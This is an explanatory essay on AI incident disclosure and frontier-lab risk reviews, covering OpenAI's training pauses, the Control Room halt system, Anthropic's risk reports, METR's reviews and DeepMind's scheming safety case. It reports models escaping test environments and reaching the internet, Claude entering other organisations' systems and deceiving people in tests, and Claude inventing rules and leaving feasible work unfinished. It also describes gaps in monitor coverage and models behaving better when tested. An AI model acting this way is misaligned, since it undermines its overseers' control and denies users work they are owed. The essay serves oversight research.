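Companies decide which faults to write about and when. Anthropic said in its 2025 account that it did not usually share so much technical detail. In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI mainly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The blogger Willison (2025) called that statement "relatively thin" but praised OpenAI's later, longer account as similar to a good post-mortem of an outage. Because companies choose what to publish, nobody can use these accounts to calculate how often AI services degrade, and a year with more post-mortems may only mean that companies were more open.

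The choice of figures in a notice also matters. On 9 September 2025 Anthropic wrote on its status page that the routing fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, in a notice quoted by Willison (2025). The notice mentioned that the impact had grown from 29 August, but Anthropic did not publish the 16% figure or the 30% figure for Claude Code users until eight days later.

A company may also reduce quality on purpose. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. In June it launched Claude Fable 5 with hidden measures that made the model less effective at helping develop advanced language models. Anthropic had disclosed them in the model's technical report (Breunig, 2026, *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*), but users got no indication when they were active. The company estimated that the measures affected about 0.03% of traffic, according to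 the Russian news report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026). It removed them on 10 June, after two days, and later called the secrecy a mistake.

Hidden limits also make later incident reports harder to interpret. Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (2026) reports that when users complained in November 2026 that Claude was sabotaging their machine-learning projects, Anthropic denied it and blamed excessive caution. During long tasks, Claude sometimes invents rules for itself and keeps following them after they are no longer useful. Anthropic's own tests support part of this explanation, since Claude Mythos 5.2 left feasible programming work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. But after June, users had good reason to suspect a hidden restriction. Asking Claude doesn't resolve the question because, as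 Breunig points out, a model's apology is not evidence of what happened.

Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and that the non-profit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusions. These results are consistent with OpenAI's claim that it has reduced sycophancy. Outsiders cannot run the same tests on the April 2025 update, because OpenAI withdrew it after a few days.

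Status pages provide dates but often little else at first. Eight minutes after OpenAI opened an incident on 27 October 2026, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected components but not the cause or the share of requests affected. A business that depends on such a model could run the same few hundred tasks every day and compare the results with those dates. It could also send the tasks through two suppliers. In August 2025 the routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service, so a persistent gap between Amazon's results and Anthropic's would have pointed to the servers rather than the model. Such a check might have revealed the fault at its worst, but when it affected 0.8% of requests, only Anthropic had enough data to find it.

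## Risk reviews and pauses at frontier AI laboratories

Anthropic could calculate how often its servers misrouted requests because it had millions of requests to count. But AI laboratories have almost no incidents to count for the risks that worry them most, such as a model escaping its developers' control or helping someone make a biological weapon. A company that judges such a risk to be low may be wrong from the start, or become wrong when it trains a stronger model or gives an old one new tools. It has to rely on near misses, tests and outside reviewers to find out.

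### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its policy on severe risks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results on practice tasks) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never paused development over safety before.

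OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for what a model can do rather than how often incidents occur. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, even if nobody plans to release it. A capability threshold can therefore stop work before the first accident, which an incident count can't do. However, it doesn't show whether the safeguards work, and they failed in July.

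Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. It allocated monitoring by estimated risk, as a hazard log does when it assigns less monitoring to a lower risk class. By August, the company required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tool-using tests of models above a certain capability. This monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models.

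In September a research model gained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) recounts that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the monitoring system had caught the event. The summer's correction to monitoring therefore worked, but another correction failed to stop the model from getting out.

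Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after July, OpenAI had removed many connections between its training systems and the internet but kept some for logging, measurement and authentication. When OpenAI used AI agents to look for weaknesses in these services, they found them in almost every one. The assumption that the remaining connections were safe was therefore wrong for nearly all of them, not only where the September model got through.

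### Training without the internet

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It could impose this restriction before engineers understood every fault, just as Waymo could withdraw from freeways. OpenAI intends to keep the restriction until it considers its other safeguards adequate.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a halt mechanism that the company also built. Each research job gets an identifier. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. A monitoring system can withdraw permission, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests.

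The 35 seconds cover only the last step, stopping the job after the order is given. In August, OpenAI's target was to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish a false alarm before they were expected to pause the job. A model could therefore keep working for an hour before anyone gave the order. OpenAI has removed this wait for one kind of event. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports.

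Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and its guidelines include investigating incidents. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, so an approved case may be much less thorough than an aviation engineer would expect. Still, if each job has an identifier and a safety case, an investigator can trace an incident to the assumption in the safety case that it contradicts.

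OpenAI requires a safety review before its own staff start using a research model, and another before the model is released to the public. Both are sensible times to reopen a hazard log, because the conditions of use change even if the model does not. Employees give the model real files and credentials, and the public gives it tasks the company would not have anticipated.

### Checking whether OpenAI's corrections work

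If escapes like those of July and September would happen on average twice every three months without a fix, there would still be about a one in four chance of seeing none in nine weeks. Nine weeks without an escape in the autumn therefore could not show that OpenAI had solved the problem.

The first of OpenAI's two better sources of evidence is its practice of having teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet from inside the training environment. If OpenAI records every attempt as well as every success, it has the denominator that Bouke found missing from reports on agents. Because these models are told to break out, their success rate would not measure how often models try unprompted, but it would show whether containment was getting weaker relative to the models.

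The other is to replay old incidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on one problem for a long time. During limited use inside the company, it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. A replay quickly shows whether a fix works on failures that have already happened, which was still an open question a year after Waymo's school bus fix.

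Some former staff doubt that procedures are enough. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned and argued that people "need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws" (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). The Nimrod inquiry supports Robinson, since the aircraft was lost even though it had a safety case and three organisations to check it. But culture matters less when a job cannot run without permission from Control Room than when the safeguard is a document that people can sign without reading.

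### Anthropic's periodic reports

The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to publish a report on severe risks every three to six months, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Each report describes the threats, evidence and safeguards, analyzes the risk, and reviews past decisions. Reports appeared in February and August 2026, so the interval so far has been close to the six-month maximum.

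Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, the automation of research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The part on misalignment is closest to a safety case, dividing the argument into numbered claims and grading them in words such as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". The evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, tests of the current models, and monitoring of their use inside the company.

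*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of that report by the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that only about half of the text that agents process ever passes through the main monitor. A filter then selects about 50 agent sessions a week for people to read. If the number of sessions doubles while people still read only 50, the number of problems could double without reviewers finding any more of them.

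Incidents can change the rating in a report, as in August, when Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The security blog attributes this to incidents in which Claude got into other organisations' computers, while ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* gives more weight to what Claude Mythos 5 did in tests. Anthropic also lists its own lapses. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* includes examples of agents that ran without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources. These were near misses in the ordinary sense, and few laws would have required anyone to report them.

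### Four incidents among 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard it was to find four incidents. In each, Claude was taking a test of hacking skills and had been told it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. In August, while assembling records for outside reviewers, staff noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident, from January.

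Anthropic already had evidence in its files relevant to misalignment risk when it rated that risk "very low" in February. The reviewers who prompted the discovery of this evidence had not yet started reading.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and no further incident of similar severity turned up. The two searches give very different frequencies:

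| Search | Transcripts | Incidents | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Widest | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

Incidents per transcript fell 2,600-fold between July and September mainly because most of the added transcripts came from work in which such an incident could hardly have happened, not because Claude became safer by that factor. A better measure of exposure would be the number of hacking tests in which Claude had an unintended internet connection. All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are closer to one event than to four for estimating how often a test is misconfigured.

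### METR's reviews

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed the August report's treatment of misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought low risk was the best guess but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They attributed the low risk more to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

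When reviewers agree that risk is low, their reason matters more than the agreement. The judgement may still hold for a stronger model if risk is low because safeguards work. If risk is low because the models are not yet capable enough to do great harm, the judgement no longer holds when a more capable model arrives, and Anthropic trains more capable models several times a year.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It did neither, and they did not change their conclusions.

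METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on the February report's section about automated research. It agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence that came from elsewhere or appeared later. It found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR had much deeper access for the corresponding section in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. Although the current risk is tolerable for an operator in that position, its hazard log may not give warning of the next one.

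How long a risk judgement stays valid has been an issue since Anthropic's pilot report of 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its conclusion about two Claude models would also apply to future models within a stated scope. This saves work on small updates, provided somebody checks each new model against the scope. METR has since come to prefer assessing a whole company at regular intervals to assessing one model at its release, as it explains in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). Employees may use a model for months before release, so a review on launch day can come after much of the exposure to its risks.

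### A safety case without a system description

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the safety case as if a decision to deploy the model depended on it. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

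The reviewers asked for the documents that engineers in other industries would expect, starting with those that identify hazards and quantify risks. DeepMind had published none of these with its paper. DeepMind may have them internally, but an outsider who hears of an incident has no list of hazards to compare it with. The reviewers also could not tell whether harm that the model caused by mistake was in scope.

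The paper also does not describe the system. "The model" could mean the language model alone, or the language model together with its memory, tools and safeguards. If a team later connects it to a tool that can change live software, nobody can tell from the paper whether the safety case still applies. The case covers "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. Exposure could therefore grow greatly without contradicting the document.

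Barrett and colleagues want a developer to state and justify how long a safety case is valid, but they do not suggest a specific period. In its documentation for the model, DeepMind assumes that if one model stays below an alert threshold, so will any model developed before the next regular test. The reviewers object that the developer is working to increase some of the abilities that would undermine the case, because they also make a product more useful. They want the case to specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid, which is close to a safety performance indicator. An expiry date alone would not be enough, because a large improvement can come the week after a test.

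No accident of this kind is on record, so the reviewers looked for precedents elsewhere. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues challenge this assumption with two examples, the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital is a weaker one because its loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

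DeepMind could fairly answer that the reviewers held a research paper to the standard of a deployment decision. The reviewers acknowledge that they could not tell which of the two it was. They also praise the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument and say the argument's gaps are typical of the field.

### The three approaches as hazard logs

Compared with the log that a shuttle operator would maintain, all three have gaps, though in different places.

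| Item in a hazard log | OpenAI | Anthropic | DeepMind's safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named hazards | Risk categories with capability thresholds; a safety case for each agent job in research | Three threats, one divided into numbered claims | One type of harm; no published hazard list |
| Assumed frequency | No published figure for severe harm | Words, such as "low" or "very unlikely" | None; the claim is that the model is unable |
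| Exposure | Stages of use, without published amounts | Transcripts searched; share of agent activity monitored | "Internal deployment", undefined |
| Triggers for review | Wider use, a capability threshold, an alert | Every three to six months | The next regular capability test |
| Independent audit | Four outside organisations, from November 2026 | METR and others | One review, from published material |

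OpenAI has the most triggers for a risk review. It also reassesses its reports on its most capable models at least every six months to comply with EU rules, and revises them if further training or a new integration raises the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Revising the reports after such changes is close to the British rule that a change in the operating environment should reopen the hazard log.

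A trigger is of little use unless it requires the operator to act. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop when it cannot show that risks are under control. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company does need to be able to respond to threats it did not foresee when it wrote its rules. But an operator that decides case by case whether to pause is under the most pressure to continue when a review goes badly.

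Outside audit is changing fastest. In October, METR began to get access to Anthropic similar to an employee's, under an arrangement described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The security consultant Jacob Krell objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," although he preferred six to none. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. He thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

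The DeepMind review took about four person-months to respond once to one published safety case. Apollo's 24 person-months would cover six reviews of that size, but OpenAI requires a safety case for every research job that involves agents. Many of those safety cases must be short or shared between jobs, but the assessors will still be able to review only a sample.

### Whether a frequency means anything here

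Suppose a laboratory runs ten million agent sessions in a year without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the catastrophe rate is at most three per ten million sessions, with 95% confidence. That limit still allows about three catastrophes if the laboratory runs another ten million sessions next year. Running more sessions each year doesn't reduce this number, because the limit on the rate falls by the same factor as the number of sessions rises. The limit also may not apply to next year's sessions, because they will run on different models.

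Barrett and colleagues had other reasons not to quantify the strength of DeepMind's evidence. The probabilities would have been highly subjective, and the tests overlapped, so each added less than it seemed to. The main disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right thing, which calculation could not resolve. OpenAI similarly doubts that safety cases for AI can soon match those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unpredicted behaviour. A precise figure for an unprecedented harm could make managers more confident in the estimate than the people who produced it.

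However, describing risk in words also has a drawback. Nobody can tell whether Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" means that the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. The Nimrod team's "improbable" was just as hard to check. Barrett and colleagues also criticise DeepMind for leaving known doubts unresolved without quantifying the risk or explaining why it was acceptable.

Laboratories can count the events that precede harm, as Denney and Pai did with the taxiing aircraft. In a hypothetical example, agents make one serious attempt to get around their limits per million sessions, the monitor misses one attempt in ten, and containment fails for one in 50 of the missed attempts. Ten million sessions a year would then produce ten attempts and 10 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.02 escapes, or one escape every 50 years. But a model clever enough to evade the monitor may also be clever enough to defeat the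 containment. If every model that evades the monitor also defeats containment, the rate rises to one escape a year.

The sceptics are therefore right that the 50-year figure is worthless as a forecast, but the first two inputs are still useful. If attempts rise from one to four per million sessions after an update, reviewers know that something has changed, whatever they believe about catastrophes. Apollo will examine the claim that OpenAI's models have not attempted to subvert their developers during internal use, and one confirmed attempt would refute it.

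Even these counts can mislead, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August report. Rates from real use are safer to rely on than rates from tests, and a log should record the two separately, with the model version for each. It can rate the severe outcome in words instead of numbers, as long as the entry states the basis for the judgement. METR's "low" rating in October rested mainly on the models' limited capability, so that entry should be reviewed before anyone starts using a stronger model.
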